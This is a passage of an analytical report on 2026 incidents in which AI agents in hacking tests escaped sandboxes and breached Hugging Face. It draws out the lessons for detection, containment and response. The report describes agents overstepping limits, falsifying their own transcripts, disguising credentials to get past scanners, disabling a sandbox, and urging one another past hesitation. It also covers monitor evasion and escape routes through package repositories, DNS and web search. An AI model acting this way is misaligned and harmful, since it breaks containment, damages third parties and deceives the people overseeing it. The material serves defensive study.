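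Jake Williams, an outside expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), says OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the repository but failed to add monitoring, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". He relied on OpenAI's own report, which may leave out some measures but supports his main criticism. The report mentions no alert between July 5 and July 19, although agents filled a new message board and made themselves administrators of the repository again during that time.

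The clearest gap in OpenAI's sensors is in detecting unusual volume. On July 20, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI copied the part of the repository that contained the main message board and found about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names that began with the two letters agents used to mark their messages, and most of those were fragments of files. Counting new folders would probably have revealed the board, even to someone who could not understand the messages. OpenAI is now adding checks for unusual volumes of traffic on permitted connections.

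On July 19, by contrast, the alert came early enough for staff to have prevented much of the damage. The monitoring tool flagged the calls at 12:03 UTC. Agents did not read the 956 stored secrets until 14:43, and staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Another sensor would have added little that afternoon, but a quicker decision could have kept the agents from reading the secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool, so OpenAI might also have lost its sensors if the delay had been longer.

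OpenAI did not learn from any of these alerts that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already done so, according to OpenAI's Black Hat talk. Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's repository in its own investigation. Security teams have long exchanged such traces after human intrusions. Here, the two companies had been investigating the same agents separately, and they identified the attacker within a day by exchanging what they had found.

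### Weak signals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses an AI model to pick out real signals from the daily noise in its security records. The company discovered the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which had revealed it alone.

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, writes that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too minor for anyone to escalate. A patient human intruder also tries to stay below the threshold for escalation, and correlating weak signals is an established way to detect this. The agents were not patient, but they spread their work over many short-lived sandboxes, which may have had a similar effect. They also generated far more events than a person would, which gave defenders more signals to correlate but also more noise to search through.

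The agents ran their first command on a production worker on a Saturday, and Hugging Face shut them out on the Monday. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". That wording suggests that some weekend alerts had previously waited. If so, Hugging Face also lost time getting alerts to someone who could act on them, although its sensors and triage caught the intrusion within about two days.

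### When an alert becomes an incident

IANS's title calls the breach an incident response failure, which fits the June warning well. By July 8 the sensors were also part of the failure. The two problems are connected, because leaders who had not understood the message board had no reason to watch for a new one.

OpenAI has since set a stricter rule for alerts from its monitors of agents' reasoning. When an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to show that it is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the rule had applied to the tool that raised the alarm on July 19, staff would have paused the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

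It is less certain that the rule would have changed the outcome on June 27. The alert was correct, because agents were scanning the network. But a responder who takes "false" to mean "caused by one of our own tests" would still let the run continue. IANS recommends deciding in advance which unexpected agent actions count as an incident, and lists unauthorised access, scanning, credential use, persistence and attempts to get around controls. The June scan would have counted as one. OpenAI is developing similar triggers, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.

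OpenAI also found that behaviour like this does not clearly fall under either its safety or its security procedures. A security analyst might see only a test behaving oddly, and an alignment researcher might see a model cheating but not recognise that a server has been compromised. The new procedure is meant to name the teams that must take part and the people who can stop a run.

### Signals that work for people and agents

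Elastic listed which of its existing detection rules apply to each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion. It recommends concentrating on four outcomes, none of which depends on whether the intruder is a person: a worker starts a program that it does not normally run, something collects passwords or keys, someone uses those credentials in an unusual way or from a new place, or a program contacts an unusual destination.

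Examples from both companies in July show where each signal helps and where it is inadequate, though the matches are approximate.

| Signal | Activity that fits it | Activity it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected program on a worker | The first command on a Hugging Face worker | An agent obtaining cloud storage keys without running code on Hugging Face's machines |
| Reading of secrets | The reading of 956 stored secrets at OpenAI | A worker returning its own configuration, which it also reads in normal use |
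| Credentials used from a new place | Repeated enrolments in Hugging Face's VPN, each from a new address | The 14 exposed user credentials, because customers log in from many places |
| Unusual destination | Workers sending results to a public service that records web requests | Workers fetching orders from a dataset on Hugging Face's own platform |

One signal can reveal activity that doesn't appear in another. The file leak on the morning of July 11 started no new program, but agents soon used the leaked credentials through outside services, and that use might have looked odd in the cloud provider's records. Elastic therefore advises combining records from individual machines with those from clusters and cloud accounts. Unusual outgoing data transfers alerted AISI to its own case.

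Elastic lists eight rules for code running on a worker and 22 for the misuse of credentials in clusters and cloud accounts. The difference partly reflects how finely the company divides its rules, but it is consistent with noze's conclusion that the intrusion depended more on identities than on code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly finds that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. It advises watching machine identities, accounts that belong to programs, for signs that one is "behaving like a very fast, very tireless human".

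Elastic sells the rules it recommends, and some of the features it promotes require a recent version of its software. It used mock data to show how its AI tool would link the alerts. That is weaker evidence than a test on Hugging Face's records, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the rules would raise. Elastic says its rules don't provide complete coverage, especially against agents built to evade them. On June 27, the test continued even though the alert worked, so even a perfect rule would not have been enough.

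The signals are also harder to use inside a sandbox than on a victim's systems, because an agent in a hacking test constantly runs unfamiliar programs and looks for secrets as part of its task. Elastic still advises keeping alerts active for all four signals, even when an approved agent is behind the activity. Behavioural signs, such as repeating an action that has already worked, can help analysts sort these alerts, though Elastic would not block anything based on those signs alone.

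Shared services are probably the best place to watch. Whatever an agent's task, it has no legitimate reason to create administrator accounts on a package repository or install plugins there, and OpenAI's agents did both in June. Detection is harder when an action looks harmless on its own, such as leaving a note in the repository, and becomes a serious problem only when hundreds of agents do it. IANS therefore recommends collecting all agents' logs centrally and comparing them across runs. At OpenAI, many agents logged in to the first repository with the same credential, so the account name alone could not have shown which agent had done what.

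### Reading the agents' reasoning

Investigators of a human intrusion can see what the intruder did but usually have to infer why. An agent writes down much of its reasoning, so a developer can use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reviews that reasoning and the agent's tool use for signs of misconduct. The closest counterpart for human intruders is intercepted conversations, which contain only what the intruders chose to tell each other.

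OpenAI had such monitoring before July, but focused it more on agents that write code for its staff than on research workloads such as ExploitGym. In its August report, OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible. Agents had been on the internet for more than three days before the first leak from a Hugging Face worker, and they wrote openly about what they were doing. When one found the main board, it reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI made this judgement knowing what to look for, and its report gives no rate of false alarms. Tens of thousands of agents were taking hacking tests, so a monitor that reacted to every mention of an exploit would have paged staff constantly. An earlier page would have helped only if staff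 had acted on it, and they did not do so in June.

The agents' attempts to falsify their records strengthen the case for reading their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. These agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but apparently had little interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read their plans there. Agents also gave malicious material harmless descriptions. One presented a code change at Hugging Face as a temporary network diagnostic. A reviewer who can read the agent's reasoning is much more likely to recognize such a deception than one who sees only the description.

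Monitoring an agent's reasoning is less useful when the agent has convinced itself that it is doing nothing wrong. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published its malicious package after deciding that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that looked only for admissions of wrongdoing would have found few, and would have had to compare the agent's actions with what its task allowed. OpenAI's monitors examine tool use and sequences of actions as well as reasoning, which should help.

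Reviewing transcripts long after a run can also reveal incidents. Anthropic found its own this way, but its first search missed one, and the reviews came too late to stop the agents.

Agents might also learn to hide their reasoning if monitors got in their way. In July they often planned around automated checks. For example, when a scanner for exposed credentials rejected an upload, an agent looked for a way to disguise the credential. Part of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obscure what they are doing. If a developer trained a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the model might stop writing down incriminating thoughts but otherwise behave as before.

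By late August, OpenAI had extended the monitoring to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and it aimed to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The system it described in October has probes that read the model's internal activity and a second model that reviews its behaviour, followed by an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response. The probes could be valuable because they do not depend on what an agent writes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still prioritises sandboxes during research and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, includes monitoring at both stages.

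OpenAI's coding product also offers a second model that checks commands needing elevated permissions before an agent runs them. It blocks risky commands or asks the user to confirm them. The ExploitGym agents worked without this reviewer, but in preliminary experiments on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it existed up to July 21 and found several gaps (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026).

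### Models that refused the evidence

When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack, it sent the data to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because real attack code looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the data from leaving the company.

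Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. In a passage Schneier quotes, the company adds that GLM-5.2 helped it decipher most of the agents' encrypted material.

The refusals would have caused the same problem after a human intrusion, since the filters react to the material, not its author. But reading the events by hand is a poor alternative when an intruder leaves more than 17,000 of them. Hugging Face and Lee both recommend that, before an incident happens, organisations choose and test a model they can run themselves.

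The investigation also depended on logs that the agents carelessly left on their base at Modal. Hugging Face matched these logs to its own platform records. A careful human intruder would have deleted them or kept them out of reach, leaving the victim with a much less complete account of the intrusion.

Lee reports that the evidence was full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that responders could not tell from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). For this reason, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee argues that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. He also helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, which contains the same argument, so the two sources are not independent.

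The advice is sensible for getting systems back into service but risky as a substitute for finding out what happened. OpenAI's leaders did not understand how the agents had been using its repository when the company rebuilt it in early July, and agents soon found another way out.

### Records that the agents could change

About 7% of the OpenAI transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed were unreliable because they contained false entries. In the most advanced method of falsification, an agent broke out of its container and replaced part of the system that carried out its commands, but its preparations remained visible in the transcript. The 7% figure is a minimum, because the false entries the researchers found were obvious and they may have missed better forgeries.

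Defenders commonly protect logs from human intruders by sending copies to a machine the intruder cannot reach. This practice partly worked against agents. Some agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but these were not the authoritative record, and the researchers found no case of an agent changing that record. A separate copy offers less protection against false entries, because the agent falsifies the information before it is stored. A defender would need to compare the entries with a second record the agent cannot reach, such as the network's own logs.

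Faults unrelated to tampering also left gaps. Container restarts erased recent activity from many transcripts, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers had to estimate when each one happened. To check how much was missing, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the main board, so agents that misbehaved alone are probably under-represented.

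The researchers also had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of their analysis, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI and producing well over a thousand pages. The researchers noticed no lies in its reports but could not rule them out, and they worried that reading so many messages between cooperating agents might make the model more inclined to cover for them.

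A second analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts outside the company. Hugging Face avoided this problem by accident, because the commercial models it asked for help refused. It did not yet know whose model had attacked it, and might otherwise have given the evidence to GPT-5.6 Sol.

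## Which containment practices carry over?

Most standard ways of containing a human intruder also work against agents. In the 2026 cases, they usually failed where someone had left a gap, such as a password that many programs shared or a service with more connections than it needed. OpenAI concludes from its own incident that limited rights, separate networks and strong authentication matter as much as ever, but that defenders should not rely on any one of them. The main difference is that agents can make many more attempts. A human intruder may overlook a small gap or lack the time to pursue it, but thousands of agents stuck on the same obstacle will probably find it.

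### Limited rights and short-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the rights its task requires. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from theft, because a thief can use them only briefly before they expire.

Both companies had fallen short of this. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential, which let them write to the package repository although they only needed to read from it. At Hugging Face, one credential gave administrator rights over several clusters. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, adds that a fixed database password and a reusable VPN key widened the damage there. By Intelliway's count, agents enrolled in the VPN 181 times, whereas a single-use key would have admitted only one machine.

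Short-lived credentials offer less protection while the intruder is still inside. The cloud credentials that agents took from Hugging Face's workers were already temporary, but code on a worker could request new ones.

CoSAI recommends issuing a credential for each task and revoking it when the task ends. It also recommends keeping the credential away from the agent by having a program outside the sandbox add it to approved requests. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes an OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Keeping credentials away from the agent would prevent this kind of accident, because the agent would never see the token.

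An agent's rights can also be too broad because they let it change other people's data. CoSAI recounts an Australian case in which a consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled a stranger's without being asked. The agent was allowed to use the booking system, so no sandbox would have stopped it. CoSAI argues that an agent's credential should specify whose data it may change, not only which functions it may use. Here the gym's system lacked the check, so the agent's operator could have enforced such a limit only by screening the agent's requests.

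### Egress control and indirect routes

OpenAI's egress control blocked direct connections, and in a July update on the incident, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the ExploitGym environment had no direct internet access. The agents got out through the package repository, which had its own internet connection.

An operator therefore has to account for indirect routes as well as direct ones. On July 20, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes. It also cut their access to the package repository, which it later removed from that environment. High-risk work is no longer allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, except for a cached service that specific tasks need. Two independent sets of controls now enforce these limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI also added controls to stop a compromised service from changing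 its own network limits, as agents had done on July 19 when they created public entry points to its cloud environment.

The connection to the AI model can be a way out of the sandbox. CoSAI describes tests of nine leading models against a hardened sandbox whose only permitted connection was to the service that ran the model. Some agents used that service's built-in web search to reach outside sites. CoSAI therefore advises treating every permitted connection as a possible route for stolen data. Marchand and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping the connection to the model outside the container.

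CoSAI also recommends checking before every run that the sandbox enforces its rules. A simple check for internet access would probably have revealed that the agent's container in one Irregular exercise was connected directly to the internet. It might have missed the routes agents took through other machines in other exercises, unless someone had tested those machines too. OpenAI has said it will review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and what isolation it expects from testers.

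### Separate networks and virtual machines

Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. Hugging Face had done this for its source code, which was available only from its internal network. The agents found a key to the source code service at 19:32 on July 11, but they also needed the VPN key to get onto that network. They found it 46 minutes later, also among the cluster's stored secrets. The VPN would have been a much stronger barrier if Hugging Face had kept the VPN key somewhere else.

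Against human intruders, segmentation mostly protects valuable systems. With agents, operators also have a reason to separate sandboxes that contain nothing valuable, because these can still become dangerous if their agents can exchange findings. Giving each sandbox its own network doesn't prevent this if all of them can write to the same service. OpenAI's agents even left messages in folder names.

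OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, which isolate it better than containers. But the July cases are weak evidence that virtual machines are enough on their own. The two agents that broke out of their containers on July 9 got no further than the surrounding virtual machine, but one still reached the internet through the repository.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The escapes suggest that OpenAI cannot treat a virtual machine as a final barrier.

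An agent must not control its own sandbox, whatever type of sandbox it is. CoSAI cites research by the company Ona in which Claude Code got around a list of forbidden programs. When a sandbox blocked its next attempt, Claude Code switched the sandbox off and continued. A human intruder would also disable a barrier if possible, but this agent was doing ordinary work when the sandbox got in its way.

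### Patching, and flaws without a patch

Patching works only against known flaws. Faster patching might have stopped the agents on July 19, when they used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to gain root on one of the repository's machines. It could not have stopped them on July 8, when they reached the internet through a flaw in the repository that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

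CoSAI thinks no one can promise flawless software, so it asks operators to allow no known exploitable flaw in the software that isolates an agent, measure how quickly they install fixes, and name a substitute protection wherever they cannot patch promptly. In the tests of nine models, some agents got around a filter because of a mistake that the Linux documentation had warned about for a decade. Newer models searched more thoroughly in other respects but did not find this route. CoSAI suggests that safety training may have suppressed the behaviour, but advises against relying on that.

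Developers can also use agents to look for flaws before other agents exploit them. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to attack its research environments regularly. Regular testing matters because staff keep changing the systems, and two changes that are harmless on their own can together create a flaw. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the July sandbox before the incident, so a single successful test was evidently not enough.

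For the same reason, independent layers protect against agents better than several copies of one control. If two firewalls use the same faulty rule, an agent that finds the fault can pass both. OpenAI's two network layers should do better, as long as no single administrator account or shared service controls both. That condition matters because on July 19, agents took over the accounts that managed a whole cluster.

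### Decoys

Defenders sometimes plant fake passwords or set up fake servers that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any use of one is a strong sign of an intruder. A SANS article by Lee recommends using such decoys widely, including fake package registries and whole fake clusters, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. He expects them to slow an agent down as well as reveal it.

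The agents' behaviour in July gives some support to Lee's claim. They collected credentials in bulk and quickly tested whether they worked, so a planted credential would have raised an alarm at the first test. METR also found that agents were weak at anticipating an opponent. But the claim may be too strong, because some models in Anthropic's simulated exercise recognised that their environment was fake. OpenAI added decoys only after the incident, so the incident did not test them directly.

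Decoys such as fake credentials need some changes to work on agents. In a hacking test, an agent may have a legitimate reason to try any password it finds, so a decoy works best outside the systems the agent is allowed to attack. If each sandbox contains a different fake credential, staff can tell which sandbox a leaked one came from. Agents could warn each other about decoys on a message board, but one that mistakes a decoy for a real credential might post it there, and every agent that tried it would set off another alarm.

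### Revoking access and rebuilding

After an intrusion, responders usually cancel stolen credentials, remove the intruder's programs and rebuild affected machines from clean copies. Hugging Face had done much of this by July 16. It closed the entry routes through dataset processing, removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept, because weak rules had let agents gain root access, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

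Replacing the credentials worked well. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them when OpenAI made contact on July 20. The Cloud Security Alliance lists mass replacement of credentials among the responses that worked, along with immutable infrastructure, in which staff replace a machine with a fresh copy instead of repairing it.

OpenAI's first clean-up was less successful. It removed the known account and programs in early July, but within three days agents were online again and had a new message board. Cleaning up is harder when many agents share what they find. Shutting out a lone human intruder at least interrupts the work, but if responders stop one agent, another can read its notes, use the credentials it stole and continue from the same point. The second agent can even run on a different model, as happened when an agent reused the repository's signing key.

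Members of a human gang can also share notes, but they are harder to replace than agents. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly lost their environments without losing their progress, because they kept tools and results elsewhere. Their notes were spread across OpenAI's repository, public datasets and an account at another company, so a defender could not delete them all without help from the services that hosted them.

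The order of the clean-up also matters, because agents that are still running can write new notes to replace the ones responders delete. Deleting everything at once may also destroy evidence responders need to find the victims. On July 20, OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs and removed the agents' public files from the outside account, but it kept copies, which led it to contact Hugging Face.

OpenAI could also cut off access to the model, a step that has no counterpart after a human intrusion. Nobody can run a model without its weights, the numbers that training produces. The table lists the main steps in OpenAI's response.

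| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym and required virtual machines for research sandboxes |
| By July 23 | Shut down work with the research model's family and locked away its weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | Shut down another version from the same family that it had missed |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training |
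| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another incident |
| October 23 | Described a training environment without live internet access |

On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model behind the attack, but the next day it shut down a version that had been in light use. Locking away weights therefore has the same practical problem as revoking passwords, because the operator has to find every copy.

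### The August pause

OpenAI had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it first restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then decided for each type of work whether it could resume. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent access rights.

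In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test the research environment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A company may also shut down systems to contain human intruders, but OpenAI paused the training that was producing the possible intruders.

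OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and says the security work has delayed its research considerably.

### Another way out in September

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training had to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web. It tried its search tool and then tried to reach a search engine directly. When neither helped, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. The gap had been left open by mistake, but the agent still had to find it and work around the other restrictions.

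OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the first alert. A two-and-a-half-hour delay could therefore be serious with a more damaging agent, although OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the earlier ones. OpenAI has since blocked the route in two independent layers.

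Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The network restrictions and the shutdown system did fall short, but the monitoring worked better than in July.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their tool use. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring had worked, but the model could reach the internet.

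The assumptions came from a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to continue. A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for this kind of documentation before developers continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Developers would have to state their assumptions, which would make a faulty one easier to find. Stating the assumptions would not have revealed the DNS gap unless someone had also tested the relevant one.

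OpenAI resumed training when the pause ended on October 1. Its most advanced models no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes two related safeguards. The system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

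This addresses the failure in September, when staff knew about the problem but the run continued. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the limit would have made no difference on June 27, when staff decided to let the test continue. Halting a model's output also doesn't stop every program it has left elsewhere. If OpenAI had halted every agent in July, the control program on Hugging Face's workers would have received no new commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove it.

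### Stopping, instructing and retraining the agent

A company can lock out a human intruder but usually has no authority over him and no way to change what he wants. An agent's operator can stop the agent, give it different instructions or train the next version to behave differently, but the victim can't. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, so it had to rely on ordinary containment.

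An agent's software and instructions seem to have a large effect on how often it compromises systems outside its task. In OpenAI's preliminary retest on ExploitGym, the software and instructions from its commercial products could cut that rate to under 1% of the baseline, which used the shorter, more general instructions that OpenAI gives research models.

The figure is less reassuring for a large group of agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and 1% of 700 is seven. One agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. The comparison is rough because the agents influenced one another. Still, a very low rate may be too high when one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others.

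OpenAI also says only that the rate "can drop" this far, not that it always does. It published the result relative to a baseline, so readers cannot tell from it how often agents still attacked other systems. OpenAI also describes the set-up inconsistently, once as the one used for its coding product Codex and elsewhere as the one used for ChatGPT.

Developers also cannot use production safeguards in every test. They run some hacking tests with fewer restrictions to learn what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. For those tests, they still need a sandbox that contains the model even when it doesn't follow instructions.

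Other agents can also undermine an instruction. In July, one agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents, and to stay within their task when they find exposed credentials or new tools. It is also rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

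That last change has some support from Anthropic's replays, in which a model allowed to end a broken task did so every time. Whether training will work as well over long tasks with many agents is much less certain. OpenAI locked away the model from its July incident and plans to replace the one from its September incident with a new training run that includes further safety improvements. It did not try to correct either model and return it to use.

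Retraining also works only for models the developer still controls. CoSAI reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, left a test sandbox in August to fetch benchmark answers from GitHub. Moonshot can train its next model differently, but anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

An operator can also rerun the situations in which an agent misbehaved, which no investigator can do with a human intruder. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which a model used by its staff had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had, for no good reason, logged in to other running containers that belonged to its user and tried unsuccessfully to enter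 those of other employees. If a human intruder did the same, a security team would classify this as discovery and attempted lateral movement, and would probably not consider it minor.

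## Is an escaping agent an intruder, an insider or a faulty process?

What defenders fix first depends largely on how they describe an escaping agent. People who have written about the 2026 incidents describe one in four ways.

| View | Where the fault lies | What a defender does first |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Defences too weak for a fast, tireless attacker | Seal the sandbox, limit credentials and watch for the usual signs of intrusion |
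| Insider | More access than the job needed | Map what each agent can reach and close what it does not need |
| Operational failure | A badly set-up test | Check before each run that the sandbox matches its description |
| Alignment failure | What the model learned in training | Change the training and test the model again |

### An old kind of break-in with a new operator

SANS Internet Storm Center calls the techniques used against Hugging Face mundane and says only the autonomy was new. In its view, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing how they work. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also says that the agents invented nothing. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, but adds that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The agents did find previously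 unknown flaws, but searching for such flaws is a technique intruders have always used.

A defender who treats an escaping agent as an intruder can use decades of experience without first settling what the agent wanted. SANS Internet Storm Center advises treating an agent's sandbox like the sealed machines on which analysts run malware. It also warned that a sandbox with no web access may still leak through DNS. The security firm Check Point had found such a leak in ChatGPT's code sandbox, which OpenAI fixed in February 2026, and skilled human intruders had used the same trick for years. Knowledge of human intruders had thus drawn attention to DNS months before an OpenAI agent in training got online through a gap in DNS filtering in September.

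This is also the only one of the four views that is useful to a victim. Hugging Face could not inspect OpenAI's tests or change how OpenAI trained its models. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) makes the related complaint that official guidance on AI safety leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The comparison works less well inside the operator's own network. On June 27, OpenAI's responders were looking for an intruder when they traced a scan to one of their own tests, and they let it continue.

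The intruder view may also lead defenders to expect sabotage that does not come. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports on the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. About 55% of the people behind them used AI to help weaken or disable defences. No published account of the 2026 escapes describes an agent weakening or disabling a victim's or operator's security tools. The two findings are not strictly comparable, since the first concerns what people sought help with and the second what agents did. Dekel and Fakterman found that even agents working for criminals leave distinct traces while using standard tools, so a defender who takes the intruder view still needs to learn some new signs.

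### A trusted employee who oversteps

*AI Agents Are Escaping. What Happens Next?*, from the security firm Illumio, quotes Kimmie Farrington, a security engineer at IBM, who thinks AI could be both a company's most useful insider and its most dangerous one. Illumio bases the comparison on access, not intent. An agent can do damage with only the permissions it was given and its own interpretation of the goal.

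The insider view fits the events of May at OpenAI better than the intruder view does. Agents set up the first message board with a credential that OpenAI had issued to them, without exploiting a flaw. A tool that looked for stolen passwords would have found a legitimate user with a valid one. The insider view also explains the June 27 decision fairly well, because organisations tend to excuse odd behaviour from people they know.

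Illumio recommends first mapping which systems the agents' workloads actually communicate with and comparing that map with the intended design, then closing every connection the work does not require. The advice is unsurprising from a company that sells tools for dividing up networks, and a defender worried about outside intruders would do much the same.

The insider view is more distinctive when it includes the ways employers supervise staff. An employer may require a second signature for a risky payment and give employees a way to report wrongdoing. OpenAI's coding product has a similar check to the second signature, a model that reviews risky commands. The agents in July had neither that reviewer nor an obvious way to report what they saw.

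Employers also rely on employees' fear of dismissal or prosecution, which has no clear equivalent for agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were outsiders until they got in, because Hugging Face had not deployed them.

### A test that someone set up badly

Anthropic first described its own cases as closer to operational failures. Huang (2026) argues for that reading most fully in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Huang created MAESTRO, a method for finding threats to agents by dividing the whole system into seven layers, including the model, the infrastructure and the monitoring. He finds failures at all seven layers in both companies' incidents, but attributes Anthropic's cases mainly to operations and OpenAI's mainly to alignment.

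Huang's argument about Anthropic centers on the prompt's statement that the agent had no internet access, which he calls "a claim, not a control". The agent could in fact reach the internet, so it had two incompatible descriptions of its surroundings, and it relied on the one from its operator. Huang would generate the prompt and the firewall rules from a single file so that they always match, and would not start a run until a check had shown that nothing outside was reachable. He thinks both companies treated monitoring and the filters against hacking as a single setting. When a test requires switching off the filters, he would keep the monitoring on, with automatic shutdown.

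These measures take little effort, and an operator can verify them without understanding the model. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended.

Huang estimates that his two cheapest controls would have stopped all of Anthropic's incidents and most of OpenAI's. The estimate for OpenAI is doubtful if those controls include the connection check. OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct connections, so it could have passed a simple check, but the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package repository.

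The explanation is incomplete even for Anthropic. Huang considers it reasonable for a model to trust its operator's description, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and attacked it anyway. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence from its incident piece by piece also recognised a real system much more readily than the agent had during the run. Anthropic now writes that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers and that Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail.

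### What training taught the model

OpenAI calls its models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". On this view, a better sandbox doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is the model's tendency to go around obstacles. The model would still have that tendency wherever it ran next, perhaps without a sandbox.

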